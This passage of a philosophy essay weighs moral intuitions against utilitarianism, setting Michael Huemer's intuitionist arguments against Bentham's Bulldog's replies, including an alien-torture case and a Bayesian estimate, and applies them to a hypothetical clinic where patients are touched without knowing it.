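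People can also consider where a judgment came from and decide whether to keep it. After learning how an optical illusion works, they still see the lines as unequal but stop believing that they are. Likewise, someone who understands the debunking argument may still feel uneasy about the clinic but no longer believe that it wrongs anyone. Others will remain convinced that it does, and will be able to explain that the staff made a decision that belonged to the patient. Their conviction deserves more weight than an immediate reaction, but it isn't proof, since people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe.

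### Huemer and Bentham's Bulldog

Michael Huemer, who raised the paradox of the two levers against moderate deontologists, also thinks that ordinary moral judgments give us strong grounds to reject utilitarianism. He is an ethical intuitionist, so he thinks that if an act seems wrong, we have some reason to believe it is. In a blog post, he argued that utilitarians who reject moral intuitions have no reason to believe that enjoyment is better than suffering or that other people matter. If they accept intuitions, he argued, they also have to accept the many strong, widely shared ones that count against utilitarianism.

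*Utilitarianism is obviously wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the first half of this dilemma harder for utilitarians. They would like to say that torturing babies for fun is obviously wrong, but their theory seems to permit it if the fun is great enough. The post grants that many utilitarians avoid this conclusion by denying that sadistic pleasure is good for anyone.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, accepts that intuitions count for something but thinks intuitions about general principles are more reliable than those about particular cases. Economics has counterintuitive results too, and we don't reject the theory of supply and demand just because its implications for rent control seem wrong. People have also often made terrible judgments about particular cases, such as accepting slavery.

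Huemer had anticipated this. He replied that "individuals have rights" is as general as "we should produce more good", and that people can also support utilitarianism with particular cases, such as a child drowning in a shallow pond. This seems right, since the dispute over the clinic is partly between two general principles: that people's gains and losses add up, and that people decide what happens to their own bodies. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer also questioned the usual assumption that intuitionists should make only minor changes to common-sense morality.

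Bentham's Bulldog also argues that some words trigger a reaction that persists despite any stipulation. If someone asks whether you should abuse your spouse, supposing that it were the right thing to do, you will want to say no, even though the answer is yes by stipulation. This problem matters less for the clinic case, where the act is only a touch on the hand and most people have no such strong reaction.

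Bentham's Bulldog also argues that utilitarians have been ahead of their time. Bentham wanted to legalise homosexuality in the late 1700s, and Mill supported votes for women. This is impressive, but we can only call these views right by trusting our current moral judgments, and many who fought for such causes spoke of rights. The blogger adds that people who reason more carefully tend to give more utilitarian answers. The research on this mainly concerns whether to sacrifice one person for a greater good, and it doesn't settle whether an undiscovered touch wrongs anyone.

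The blogger Bentham's Bulldog offers a case against rights that resembles the secret clinic. Aliens will suffer terrible torture, but it becomes slightly milder each time they grab a human leg, and grabbing 100 million legs would end it. The humans never notice. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that anyone who believes in rights must weigh 100 million violations against the aliens' pain, and that it would be absurd to make the aliens go on suffering.

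Suppose there is one alien, and its torture is as bad as losing a life, which the earlier table valued at 1,000,000 units. Each leg then relieves a hundredth of a unit of suffering, so a rule that adds a fixed 500 units to every unwanted touch forbids all of them, which seems absurd. A defender of bodily rights can avoid this result by comparing the alien's whole torment with what each person loses, instead of considering one leg at a time or adding up the violations. The clinic would still be wrong, since none of its visitors is in agony. The case is therefore evidence against giving a harmless touch a large fixed weight, but not against giving it any weight. It is also a vivid judgment about a very strange case, which Bentham's Bulldog tells us to distrust as evidence.

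In *A Bayesian Analysis Of When Utilitarianism Diverges From Our Intuitions*, the same blogger argues that a clash with our intuitions is only weak evidence against utilitarianism, because even if the theory is true, we should expect clashes in cases where we have reason to think our intuitions are unreliable. This is fair, but false theories also clash with intuition, presumably more often. Suppose the true theory would conflict with common judgment in three test cases out of ten, and a false one in seven. Each conflict then favours the theory being false by 7 to 3, and five independent conflicts favour it by about 69 to 1.

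How much these judgments count together depends on how independent they are. If the judgments about Transplant, the framed man and the clinic all come from one learned aversion to mistreating people, they count for little more than a single judgment. But Huemer's examples also include keeping promises to the dying and giving a treat to a saintly person rather than a serial killer, and it is harder to trace those to the same aversion. Together, his examples therefore make a stronger case against utilitarianism than any one of them could alone. It doesn't follow that the patient has a right over their body, since someone could reject utilitarianism because of promises and still think that an undiscovered touch wrongs nobody.

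Huemer's opponents reply that his side has worse problems. In *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), Chappell argues that utilitarianism's conflicts with intuition are shallow, while those of its rivals are deep and cannot be resolved. Huemer accepts that moderate deontology has problems too, including the one shown by his lever example, but Econlib quotes him as judging these problems "to be the least bad". Bentham's Bulldog notes that Huemer has said he grows more sympathetic to utilitarianism over time.
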